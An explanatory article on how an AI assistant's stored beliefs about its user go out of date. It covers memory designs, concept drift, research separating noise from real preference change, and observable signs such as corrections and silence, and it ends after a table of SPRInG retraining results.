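# Detecting when an AI assistant's picture of its user is out of date

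## What it means for a picture of a user to go out of date

Many AI assistants keep information about their users from one conversation to the next, so that someone who has explained that she is vegetarian doesn't have to explain it again. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all do this. Over months, the assistant builds up a picture of the person's goals, constraints, tastes and values, and it acts on that picture whenever a request leaves something open. People change, however, and the picture stays the same unless something updates it.

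*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals and "background desiderata", the standards they hold without thinking to mention them. Users express their immediate desires in each request, but the assistant has to fill in the goals and standards from what it already knows about them, so it can get these wrong when that information is old.

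A user has her AI assistant book her train trips. In January she tells it that she wants the cheapest fare and does not mind changing trains. This is true until July, when she has a knee operation. Stairs now hurt, she cannot rush between platforms, and she would gladly pay twenty euros more for a direct train. It does not occur to her to tell the assistant, so it keeps booking the cheapest connection, with two changes. Its belief that she does not mind changing trains has become a stale belief, meaning one that was right when the assistant formed it but no longer holds. Silent misalignment occurs when an assistant acts against what the user now wants because of a stale belief, and neither of them can see an error.

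### Four places where the picture can sit

A user model is everything the assistant holds or infers about the user's goals, constraints, tastes and values, in any form. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts only what the system uses in a decision. The broader definition is more useful for studying staleness, because an old entry that the assistant didn't retrieve this week may determine what it books next week. The unit of a user model is the belief, which *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory design for conversational agents, defines as a compact claim about the user that the agent can act on, paired with a confidence weight.

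The most familiar way to store beliefs about a user is a list of memory entries, ideally with dates. In the simplest arrangement, which *PersistBench* (2026) describes, the system pastes short statements into the prompt before the user's request. One of them, from January, reads "cheapest fare, fine with changes". It stays unchanged until something replaces it, and its date is the only sign of how old it is.

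Other systems keep a running profile summary, a single text that a model rewrites as conversations come in. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) points out that users can read such a text, spot what is out of date and correct it. But rewriting can remove the dates. A reader can't tell from the phrase "a budget-minded traveller" whether it is based on one remark in January or on thirty bookings.

OpenAI has moved from separate memory entries to a summary, while Anthropic has moved the other way. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post on ChatGPT's memory, says that saved entries "tend to go stale over time". It replaces them with a summary that a background process keeps current, so a trip planned for July becomes a past trip once July is over. Claude used to work from a summary rebuilt every 24 hours and now saves separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to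 build on previous context*. Neither format fully solves the problem of outdated memories. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for "long-term accuracy", apparently its test of staying current, as 52.2% in 2025 and 75.1% in 2026, which still leaves about a quarter of the answers wrong.

Beliefs about a user can also be stored in trained weights. *WASP* (2026) and *SPRInG* (2026) encode a user's preferences in an adapter, a small set of extra weights specific to that user and added to a large shared model. Nobody can read a preference such as "cheapest fare" directly from an adapter, so a stale belief of this kind shows only in the model's behaviour.

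Finally, a language model draws conclusions about its user from the conversation so far, even without stored memory. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" only for these inferences. Researchers disagree somewhat about how firmly they exist inside the model. A 2024 study read users' age, gender, education and social status from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, with accuracies above 0.9. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) showed that the wording of the users' messages predicts these attributes almost as well without any language model, so the accuracies alone are weak evidence. Interventions provide better evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, altered a compact internal representation of the user in Llama-3.1-8B and flipped the model's answers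 about the targeted attribute 78% of the time, against 13% for a random alteration. The targeted edit also flipped answers about other attributes 37% of the time. In one illustration, lowering the user's inferred income moved the model's travel recommendations towards cheaper options.

An assistant may store its picture of a user in several of these places at once. For example, *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) describes a system with both timestamped entries and a continuously refined profile, and one may go out of date before the other.

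### Change in the requests and change in the wishes

Machine-learning researchers met this problem long before assistants had memories. They call it concept drift: a change over time in the relation a model has learned. Write x for the situation in which the user makes a request (the route, the distance, the luggage, the fares on offer) and y for what she wants in it, say a direct train or a connection with changes. The "concept" is the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of situation and wish. By the usual definition, which Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, set out in detail, drift has occurred if this distribution differs between an earlier time t and a later time s:

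Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pₛ(x, y)

Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), this can happen in two ways. The mix of situations she brings to the assistant, P(x), may change, or what she wants in the same situation, P(y|x), may change. A change in P(x) alone is called virtual drift, and a change in P(y|x) is called real drift. P(x) and P(y|x) often change together, as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning under Concept Drift*.

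Only real drift makes a belief about her wishes stale, but it is easy to confuse with a change in the kinds of trips she takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the operation she takes a direct train on 90% of short trips, where it is usually the cheapest option anyway, and on 20% of long ones. If half her trips are long, her overall share of direct trains is 55%. If a new job then makes 80% of her trips long, the share falls to 34%, although she wants exactly what she wanted before. A change in her trips can also hide real drift. If the operation raises her share of direct trains on long trips from 20% to 46% just as the new job begins, the overall share stays at about 55%, and a monitor that tracks only the total does not detect the change.

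Two situations can look the same to the assistant and still differ, because its x contains only what it can observe. If x had included the state of her knee, P(y|x) might not have changed at all, since she would quite possibly always have wanted a direct train when her knee was bad. In their review of drift, Lu and colleagues list changes in such hidden variables as a cause. So real drift, as an assistant observes it, need not mean that a person's values have changed. Hers (spend little, avoid pain) can stay the same while a change in her circumstances makes the belief about changing trains out of date.

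Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. The operation causes sudden drift, from one day to the next. During her recovery, she may want direct trains on bad days and cheap connections on good ones, with the good days becoming more frequent. This is gradual drift, in which two distinct concepts alternate. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines it by the falling probability of meeting the old concept and the rising probability of meeting the new one. If she instead accepts no changes of train at first, then one with half an hour to spare, then one with ten minutes, the drift passes through intermediate states and is known in the literature as incremental. Once her knee has healed, she may want the cheapest fare again, which would make the January entry correct again. Such recurring drift is a good reason to mark an old record as superseded,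 meaning that a later one has replaced it, instead of deleting it.

### What looks like a stale belief and is not

An unwanted booking does not show that a belief has gone stale, because the belief may never have been right. *MemFail* (2026), a stress test of memory systems, counts it as an error if a store turns "sushi" into "Asian food". In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models hold a chat in which the user mentions getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models' own notes recorded this in 78% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model, and one remark in one setting became a general trait. A stale belief produced a run of good bookings before the unwanted one, unlike a belief that was wrong from the start. If the belief was always wrong, it is pointless to search for the date on which the user changed, because the fault lies in how the system wrote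 the note.

People can also be inconsistent without having changed. Our traveller may one day pick a train that costs four euros more, for no reason she could name. Bayram and colleagues report an extra condition on the definition of drift to exclude such noise, which is that the new concept must last beyond a single moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) likewise requires it to stay stable for some time. Under this condition, one odd choice cannot establish a change, so some delay is unavoidable when choices are the only evidence.

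An exception differs from noise because it has a reason, and from a lasting change because that reason is temporary. Suppose a user who usually chooses cheap connections asks for a direct train in March because she is travelling with her father, who walks with a stick. Her request is clear, but an assistant would be wrong to conclude from it that she no longer wants cheap connections.

A belief about a user can also be true but applied in the wrong situation. The user wants the cheapest fare when she pays for it herself, but her employer pays for work trips, and on those she has always preferred comfort. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes concise writing, which doesn't justify leaving necessary details out of a team report. Replacing the belief would be a mistake, because it still holds in its own domain.

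An assistant can tell these cases apart only if its memory records more than the claim itself. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives every belief four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status. The evidence field separates a habit confirmed by many bookings from a guess based on one remark. The scope field limits an order of oat milk to the one delivery it was meant for. The status field marks a belief as active, superseded or retracted. A retracted belief is one the user asked the assistant to stop using, and it may still be true.

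### Why nobody notices

A belief about a user stays on the same topic after it goes out of date, so a memory system can still retrieve it. These systems commonly turn each entry and each request into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects meaning, and fetch the entries closest to the request. For a request for a train to Lyon, "cheapest fare, fine with changes" is as close a match in August as it was in February, because the distance between vectors doesn't depend on the entry's age. *PersonaMem-v3* describes this failure in Mem0, a memory store that retrieves entries this way, and *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) describes it for past conversation turns that reflect superseded preferences. A note about a knee operation is a weaker match because it has little obvious connection to trains. The note may not even exist, since Claude does not store health topics by default,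 according to Anthropic's help page.

The output also looks competent. The train user's itinerary is valid and cheap, and every statement in it is true, so nothing in it alerts her to the mistake. The mistake is easier to catch in OpenAI's example of staleness, in which a user who is back home from Singapore asks for takeaway that is still open. The reply gives the local time in Singapore and lists places there that serve at that hour, so anyone would notice the wrong city.

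She would need to notice the option that the assistant left out, which is hard to do. Cahyono tested how one stored line, "prefers short, simple answers", affects answers about everyday decisions. The share that lacked a critical piece of information rose from between 4% and 16%, depending on the model, to between 12% and 64%, and 78% to 96% of those deficient answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The stored preference in these tests was current, so the figures show how invisibly a remembered preference affects answers, not how often one is stale. But a stale preference can hide information in the same way. If the assistant books the cheap connection without mentioning the direct train, she doesn't see the one comparison that might have prompted her to object. She also can't always look up which belief the assistant relied on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list of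 sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it.

That leaves the user's own reaction, which is not very reliable. She may suppose that no direct train runs on that line, blame the railway, or accept the booking and limp because arguing would take longer. She may also start booking the painful trips herself. The assistant then receives either an acceptance, which looks like approval, or nothing. Methods that detect drift from a rise in errors need prompt feedback on each prediction, as Bayram and colleagues stress, and here the feedback is missing or misleading.

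### Tracking a state that nobody can observe

What the user wants now is therefore a hidden state, which the assistant has to estimate from sparse and partial evidence. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, frame assistant memory in this way, and *HabitusMem* gives the framing a formula. Let z be the user's present state, oₜ the latest observation, and bₜ(z) the probability that the assistant should assign to z after seeing it. Then, for a state with a handful of possible values,

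bₜ(z) ∝ p(oₜ | z) × Σ p(z | z′) bₜ₋₁(z′)

where the sum runs over all possible earlier states z′. The sum carries the old belief forward and allows for the chance that the user has changed in the meantime. The factor in front weighs the result by how well each state explains what she has just done. Lu and colleagues use the formula only as a guide to how memory ought to respond to evidence. Their system calculates no probabilities, and a trained language model writes the records.

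An example, again with invented numbers, shows what the formula requires. Suppose the assistant gives a 5% probability to "she wants direct trains" and allows a 2% chance, between one booking and the next, that a wish for cheap fares has turned into one for direct trains. She then turns down a cheap itinerary with two changes. If a traveller who wants cheap fares would do that 10% of the time and one who wants direct trains 60% of the time, the probability rises from 5% to 31%, and a second refusal at the next booking raises it to 74%. Now suppose she does want direct trains but tolerates almost anything, and would refuse only 15% of the time. Accepting the first itinerary would then be very weak evidence, and the probability should be about 6.5%. An assistant that still assumes 60% would put it at 3% and become more confident that she wants cheap fares, even though she wants direct trains.

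A drift detector is a rule that watches a stream of observations and raises an alarm when they no longer fit the old pattern. It can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it always has some detection delay, which is the time or number of observations between a change and the alarm. Reducing false alarms usually increases the delay, and vice versa. To balance the two, a builder first needs to know how often people's wishes really change and how much of the apparent change is noise in their answers. The builder then needs to work out which signs the assistant can observe, how to test them statistically, and how quickly old evidence should lose weight. Many changes don't show up in the statistics soon enough, so the assistant has to infer them from remarks about something else, such as an operation. It must then decide whether the new wish should replace the old one and whether to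 ask the user first. Finally, it has to apply any correction to the next booking.

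## How much people's preferences change, and how much they only seem to

The builder of a drift detector needs two numbers before it receives any data. One is the change rate, the probability that a given belief about the user stops being true within a given period, such as a year. The other is the noise rate, how often the user's answers and choices differ from her usual ones even though she still wants the same thing. Overestimating noise makes alarms late, and underestimating it causes false alarms. Noise is easier to measure than change because a researcher can ask the same question twice on the same day, when few people will have changed their preferences. A different answer a year later may reflect either noise or a real change.

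### Reliability and change in one formula

The largest collection of repeated measurements concerns people's appetite for risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of it from 57 samples, with a total of 579,114 people. For some measures, people report how willing they are to take risks, and for others, how often they do risky things such as smoking or gambling. There are also behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon.

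The researchers then looked at how strongly people's scores on one occasion correlate with their scores t years later. A correlation of 1 means that everyone keeps the same place relative to the others, and 0 means that the first score gives no hint of the second. Their model has three parameters:

r(t) = R × (1 − C × (1 − Sᵗ))

R, the reliability, is the share of the differences between people's answers that is not random error. C, "change", is the share of those real differences that depends on things that can change. S, the "stability of change", is how closely this changeable part resembles what it was a year earlier.

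When no time has passed, Sᵗ equals 1 and the correlation is R. If each score is the sum of a person's true willingness to take risks and a random error, and the errors on two occasions are independent, then the two scores share only the true part, so their correlation equals that part's share of the total variance. Two scores on a task with a reliability of 0.25 therefore correlate at only about 0.25 even if nobody changes. With that correlation on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 37.5% of them would give the opposite answer the second time.

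The average behavioural task has a reliability of 0.25. Self-reports of willingness reach 0.61, but at that level almost 20% of people would still switch their answer to the same yes-or-no question. Reports of how often people do something average 0.60, ranging from 0.18 for ethical matters to 0.91 for smoking.

Low reliability makes change look bigger than it is. With C at 0.4 and S at 0.8 (both invented), the bracket in the formula comes to 0.73 after five years, so self-reports would correlate at 0.45 and behavioural tasks at 0.18. Someone who had only the 0.18 might conclude that hardly anyone had kept the same appetite for risk, although people changed by the same amount in both cases. Dividing the five-year correlation by the immediate one cancels out the reliability and gives 0.73 for both measures. A builder who wants to know how much users really change therefore needs a retest after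 a few days as well as one after a year.

Bagaïni and colleagues found a similar pattern of real change for all three kinds of measure, with some change but also long-term stability. Self-reported willingness to take risks is most stable in middle age, which is a reason to assume slightly faster change for very young and very old users. But these correlations don't directly give a rate of change, because they measure whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If everybody became more cautious by the same amount, the correlations would stay the same.

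An assistant should also be careful when it compares what its user says with what she does. Self-reports and behavioural tasks are both supposed to measure appetite for risk, yet in these data the correlations between measures of different kinds were around 0.1 or lower. If our traveller calls herself thrifty and then books an expensive train, the mismatch is weak evidence that she has changed, since her words and her bookings may never have agreed.

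Averaging several readings reduces the noise. By the standard formula for averaging equally reliable measures, five readings with a reliability of 0.25 each have a joint reliability of 0.63, about that of one self-report. But most of the behavioural tasks already combined several choices, so a single booking may be noisier than a reading from one of those tasks. Some choice tasks are more reliable than average. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, a 2013 working paper, tested two tasks and found high reliability, along with characteristics that were very stable over time.

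### The same question ten times in two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring noise in individual decisions. They showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions within two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

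When nearly all participants agreed on a pair, individuals departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less. When participants were divided on a pair, individuals departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time according to the results for each pair, or 10% to 18% according to the paper's abstract. Two answers from the same person about the same pair contradict each other more often than this, because either answer may be the unusual one. Someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time will contradict herself about 24% of the time when asked twice.

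Most of the instability came from close decisions. The researchers used all of a participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to years of life gained, dependants, time on the waiting list and other factors, and then calculated a score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the less stable the choice. People also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the pairs. Accidental selections explain little of the instability, since participants in Study Two were asked to confirm every choice and reversed fewer than 2% of their choices on the repeated pairs.

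The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from different sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. The researchers then fitted models to answers generated from a fixed rule. Those models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to identify the rule exactly. So of the roughly 20 points of disagreement between a person's sessions, about 11 may come from the method and about 9 from the person.

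Boerstler and colleagues take the 9 points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. They may be right, but random wavering on close calls would also lower the agreement, and the fixed rule had no such wavering. People probably resemble their earlier selves more than the six-point gap between "same person" and "different people" suggests. The models of different people drew on all of their sessions, so they had more data and less error than the single-session models.

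These studies are small, with 19 people in the first analysis and 52 in the second, mostly Americans recruited online who had nothing at stake. Decisions about kidneys also differ greatly from decisions about train tickets. The contrast between clear and close decisions should still carry over, and it affects how much an assistant can infer from a single choice. Suppose there is a 1% chance between two bookings that the train user has stopped wanting the cheapest fare, and that after such a change she would choose the other way just as consistently as before. She now picks a direct train that costs four euros more. If this is a close decision, and she would pick the direct train 14% of the time even with her old preference, the probability that she has changed rises from 1% to only 6%. If the direct train costs forty euros more, and she would pick it only 1% of the time with her old preference,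 the probability rises to 50%. A detector that counts either booking as one "unexpected choice" ignores this difference.

Researchers can separate noise from change by repeating questions both within a session and across sessions, because disagreement within one sitting is very unlikely to reflect a change of mind. Study Two did this, and so did a later kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which showed participants the same six scenarios twice in every session.

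### Years apart, and after life events

If noise explains most low correlations, answers given a few weeks apart should correlate about as poorly as answers given years apart. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviews a literature that roughly fits this pattern. In studies with at least 100 people, the correlations for risk experiments ran from 0.13 to 0.55, and those for patience experiments from 0.09 to 0.68, with no obvious difference between short and long intervals. The true figures may be lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish.

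The two economists also followed rural households in Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. Choices in their risk experiments showed no significant correlation over time. In 2007, 19% of respondents preferred 50,000 guaraníes for certain to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, and in 2009 27% did, even after a second explanation. The gamble never pays less than the certain amount, so nobody who understood it should refuse it. If as many people chose the gamble by luck as refused it, then 38% of respondents in 2007 and 54% in 2009 had not understood the question, and their answers don't measure their appetite for risk.

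Answers to survey questions about trust were much more stable. Among the 39 people who answered in 2002, 2007 and 2010, trust in fellow villagers correlated at least as strongly over eight years as over three or five, which suggests that the differences between their answers came from measurement error rather than real change. More specific questions also tended to get steadier answers. Trust in close neighbours was usually more stable than trust in people in general, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. This is a modest argument for storing "does not mind changing trains on trips she pays for herself" rather than "easy-going traveller".

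Chuang and Schechter review many studies that found no change in people's appetite for risk or their patience after changes in income, employment, health or family composition. Other studies did find changes, including some in which people tolerated less risk after the Great Recession. The review also lists five papers in which people became more averse to risk after natural disasters and six in which they became less averse. In Paraguay, lost income, theft and illness had no consistent effect on people's answers or choices, except that households hit by illness gave away somewhat less in experiments. The review doesn't give separate figures for marriage, divorce and parenthood, so it can't be used to estimate how often each one changes people's preferences.

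These studies measure general dispositions, so even a firm finding of "no effect" would be less useful to the builder of a travel assistant than it seems. A couple with a newborn may be exactly as patient and as fond of risk as before, and still never again want the last train home with an eight-minute connection. The train user's operation is a similar case. An assistant's picture of its user contains many more practical preferences like these than general dispositions, and the research on preference stability hardly covers the practical ones.

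### Wishes about the end of life

Medical researchers have studied a more concrete kind of preference, because doctors need to know whether a patient's recorded wishes still hold. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, a 2014 review by Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, found that end-of-life wishes mostly remain stable. The newest review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), came to the opposite conclusion. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of these studies at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

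The way changes were counted inflates that rate. A patient counted as unstable after a single different answer at any point in the study, and the reviewers used the highest figure when a study reported several. Suppose that no patient's wishes change and that each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 10% chance of being wrong. Then 18% of patients will seem to have changed at least once over two interviews, and 52% will over seven, the largest number in the review. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional interview, but it had no significant relation to the length of the study or the time between interviews. Murali and colleagues read this as a sign that wishes are highly dynamic and that infrequent interviews miss the changes, but random errors in the answers would produce the same pattern.

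The changes can't all be noise, though, because several of the studies linked them to recent hospital stays, hopelessness, distress or a poor understanding of the prognosis. In one, patients who had no clear preference at first were the most likely to change. Some of these changes may be temporary, and whether a doctor should follow the newer wish is a separate question.

*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) got a very different number by using a different question. The Dutch study followed members of two associations who had written an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Every 18 months, members who had been through an event such as an illness, a death in the family, a new partner or the birth of a child or grandchild reported whether it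 had changed their wishes. Only 0.4% to 1.6% said yes, and another 1% to 2% were unsure.

Fewer than 2% of these people said that their wishes had changed, while repeated assessments found changes in at least half of the patients in some studies and in a smaller share in others. The Dutch figure is probably too low, because people who are asked whether they have changed can miss a gradual shift or may want to seem consistent. These members had also thought hard about the matter and put their wishes in writing. Their actions suggest more change than their answers do. In one of the two associations, 6% to 10% of members who had been through such an event altered their directive or wrote a new one in each period. Repeated assessments give a figure that is too high, because they count noise as change.

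How much people waver also depends on what the question is about. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six aims at the start, after 12 weeks and after 24 weeks. For each of five aims, including comfort and independence, at least 80% of participants kept the same rating, but only 61% did so for extending life. Most people want to be comfortable whatever happens, but how much they want a longer life may well depend on how much comfort they would have to give up, so it is more like the close calls in the kidney study. Evidence on such broad aims is scarce. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review, found that most studies asked about specific treatments and only four about general goals of care.

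### Moods and purchases that look like change

Some recent AI research gives much higher estimates of how much a person varies. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user and each from a different forum. They had GPT-4o fill in personality and values questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. They attribute 26% of the variation in the scores to lasting differences between people and 74% to the state a person was in when writing. If this is right, most of what an assistant learns about a user from one conversation would reflect the user's state at the time.

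The 74% includes a lot of measurement error. The researchers derived the scores by two methods, and the two sets of scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The 26% is also doubtful. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the differences between people includes the sampling error of each person's average. Averages of three random numbers have a third of the variance of the numbers themselves, so on the simplest reading of this method, pure noise would yield (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 25%. The researchers reply that noise would not produce the sensible patterns they found, such as higher neuroticism scores for posts in a forum about suicide. These patterns show that the setting has some effect on how people come across, but not how large it is. The data are public posts from 2006 to 2016, so they don't give a rate for conversations with an AI assistant.

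Shopping data can also exaggerate how much preferences change. For the recommendation system *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) compared the product categories in which Amazon customers were active in neighbouring months. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap), the average difference was 0.795, which Bae treats as evidence of pervasive preference drift. But when someone buys headphones in May and a coat in June, her situation has changed, in the terms of the previous section, because she now has headphones, while her wishes may be the same. Sparse data also raise the average, since a customer with one review a month scores 1 whenever reviews in neighbouring months fall into different categories. The system's own results suggest that little of the difference was real drift, since its ranking score fell only from 0.0643 to 0.0633 when Bae removed the division into months.

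### Which beliefs to expect to change

The evidence above supports a ranking of change rates, which a builder can use as a starting point and correct later. The rates below are judgements based on that evidence, not measurements.

| Kind of belief | In the train example | Change rate to assume | Noise in one answer or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition or value | Careful with money | Low | Moderate in self-reports, high in single choices |
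| Considered, explicit commitment | Never flies, for the sake of the climate | Low, a few per cent a year | Low |
| Trade-off between two things she values | Twenty euros against one change of train | Medium | High when the options are close |
| Practical constraint | Can manage stairs and short connections | High, and higher still after a relevant event | Low if she states it herself |
| Mood or tone in one conversation | Sounds rushed today | Not a lasting belief | High |

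The high rate for practical constraints rests on indirect evidence, partly from the Dutch study. In 2007, about 27% of each association's members reported a change in their health during the previous 18 months, while hardly any reported a change in their wishes about the end of life. Spread evenly over time, the health changes come to roughly 19% a year. The members were 60 to 70 years old on average, and many changes in health have no bearing on trains, so the figure is too high for most beliefs and most users. But it shows that circumstances can change far more often than the values behind a decision, which is a reason to give the two different rates. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which simulates users to train language models, gives them the same rate by putting each simulated user's values and background constraints in one slow-changing component. The paper acknowledges that such settings are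 not measurements of real people.

These studies give no good estimate of the rate of change for most of what an assistant stores, such as preferred departure times, how much detail someone wants in an answer or how much she will pay for comfort. They also don't show how quickly such preferences change after a move, a new job or a birth, or whether people who use an assistant every day change faster or slower than people in surveys. A company that runs an assistant could measure the rate by asking a sample of users about the same stored belief twice within a few days and once more after six months. Disagreement between the first two answers would show the noise, and any additional disagreement after six months would give the change rate.

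## Which signs of change an assistant can observe

An assistant can observe seven kinds of sign that a belief about its user may be out of date: explicit corrections; work that the user rejects, edits or undoes; repeated requests; a rise in the assistant's prediction errors; a shift in topics; reported life events; and the passage of time. Some appear with every booking and others rarely, and any of them can appear when the user's wishes haven't changed.

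### Corrections, undone work and repeated requests

An explicit correction ("no more changes of train, please") is the most useful sign, because it shows which belief it concerns and what the user now wants. But most corrections don't come from a change of mind. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, and used language models to classify them. In the sessions with Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The most common type of user kept a stable goal and was particular about the details. Users who changed their goal midway accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code, and 8.0% of the others. People have more time to change their minds over months than within one session, but even then a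 correction may concern a belief that was wrong from the start, or one that is still right but doesn't apply to this trip.

When the train user cancels a booking and buys a direct ticket for the same journey, the replacement shows what she wanted. A cancellation alone may only mean that her meeting fell through. It is also normal for users to discard some of an assistant's work. In the coding sessions, only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in the version users saved, so an assistant should look for a rise above the user's usual rate of discarding work. High acceptance can mislead too, because a traveller who has stopped reading her itineraries will accept more of them. Users who left nearly all the writing to the agent kept 65% of its code, against 56% for users who shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this difference may reflect better output or less scrutiny.

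Repeated requests are harder to interpret. If she asks for the Lyon train again in different words, the first reply probably missed something, but the assistant can't tell what, and her first request may have been unclear.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for improving agents from records of their conversations, gives each sign a weight: 1.0 for explicit ones such as a thumbs-down, and 0.8 or 0.5 for implicit ones such as rephrasing. It multiplies each weight by the confidence of the detection and takes the highest result in the session. It investigates if that result reaches 0.7 or if there was an explicit sign. Signs with a weight of 0.5 can never trigger an investigation, however many occur. This is a reasonable way to find a bad session, but a stale belief may produce only one weak sign a month, so an assistant has to add these up across conversations to notice it.

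### How often users show dissatisfaction, and what silence is worth

Most users who get a bad answer don't complain. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and 63% were labeled as containing a failure. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. Many of these conversations consist of a single request, so the user sent no second message to object in, but even in longer ones 50% of the failures were invisible. When newer models answered a sample of the same requests, failures fell from 42% to under 10%. Most were still invisible, but this means little because no real user was there to react to the new answers.

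In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback far more often in the same collection of conversations, WildChat. They read 34 conversations message by message, and in 30 of them the user's second message contained feedback. Positive feedback was rare. Much of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Liu and colleagues treat a request for something missing, such as a label on the axis of a chart, as negative feedback, and they leave out conversations without a second message. The high rate in the coding sessions probably has another cause. Programmers can often see that a program doesn't work, while someone who has booked a train with two changes gets no error message. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most closely associated with software development.

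Both studies relied on outsiders to judge whether something had gone wrong, whereas *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 messages in 107 conversations, 17.8% followed such a reply. The researchers tried to detect these messages from the text, using a measure on which random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% from the message alone, and the best methods reached about 33%. One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20% to 33% when it also received the user's previous message. One example is a user who asks for a profile text for a watch shop and then writes only "SHORTER". The sample is small, but the result suggests that an assistant should compare a user's messages with that user's own habits.

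None of these studies separates dissatisfaction caused by an outdated belief from that caused by an ordinary mistake. They do give a rough idea of how much an assistant can infer from silence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a booking is not what the user wants, that she stays silent about 79% of such bookings, and that she never complains about a good one. Her silence then lowers the chance from 30% to 25%. Ten silent bookings in a row would lower it to 4% if each silence were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because some people hardly ever complain, and such a person's tenth silence adds almost nothing to the first.

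### Prediction errors, and whether SPRInG finds real change

An assistant can look for signs of change without waiting for the user to complain. For example, it can predict which of several itineraries she will choose before showing them to her, then record after each choice whether it was right. But close decisions and unfamiliar trips produce errors even when her preferences haven't changed.

*SPRInG* applies this idea to writing. It gives each user an adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier, and scores each new text by that user as follows:

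score = (log p_base − log p_adapted) + α × log p_base

Here p_base is the probability that the general model assigns to the text, and p_adapted is the probability with the user's adapter switched on. Both logarithms are averages per token (a word or part of a word). The bracket measures novelty, which is high when the adapted model predicts the text poorly compared with the general model. The last term, with α normally set to 1, is meant to keep out garbled text, to which even the general model assigns a low probability. Suppose the general model gives two texts an average log probability of −2.0, and the adapted model gives the first −1.5 and the second −2.4. The first text scores −2.5 and the second −1.6, so the second counts as the better sign of drift. In each period the system retrains the adapter on the 30% of texts with the highest scores.

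The researchers tested this on 100 users who wrote scientific abstracts and 100 who wrote Amazon reviews, and measured how many words the generated text shared with what the user really wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full system scored 0.350 on abstracts and 0.326 on reviews, against 0.337 and 0.312 for the strongest competing method. However, the full system also looks up the user's old texts while it writes. With the adapter alone, it scored 0.324 and 0.313, which is below the competitor on abstracts and level with it on reviews. The choice of training texts had these effects:

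| Texts used to retrain the adapter | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| The 30% with the lowest scores | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| A random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| The 30% with the highest scores | 0.324 | 0.313 |

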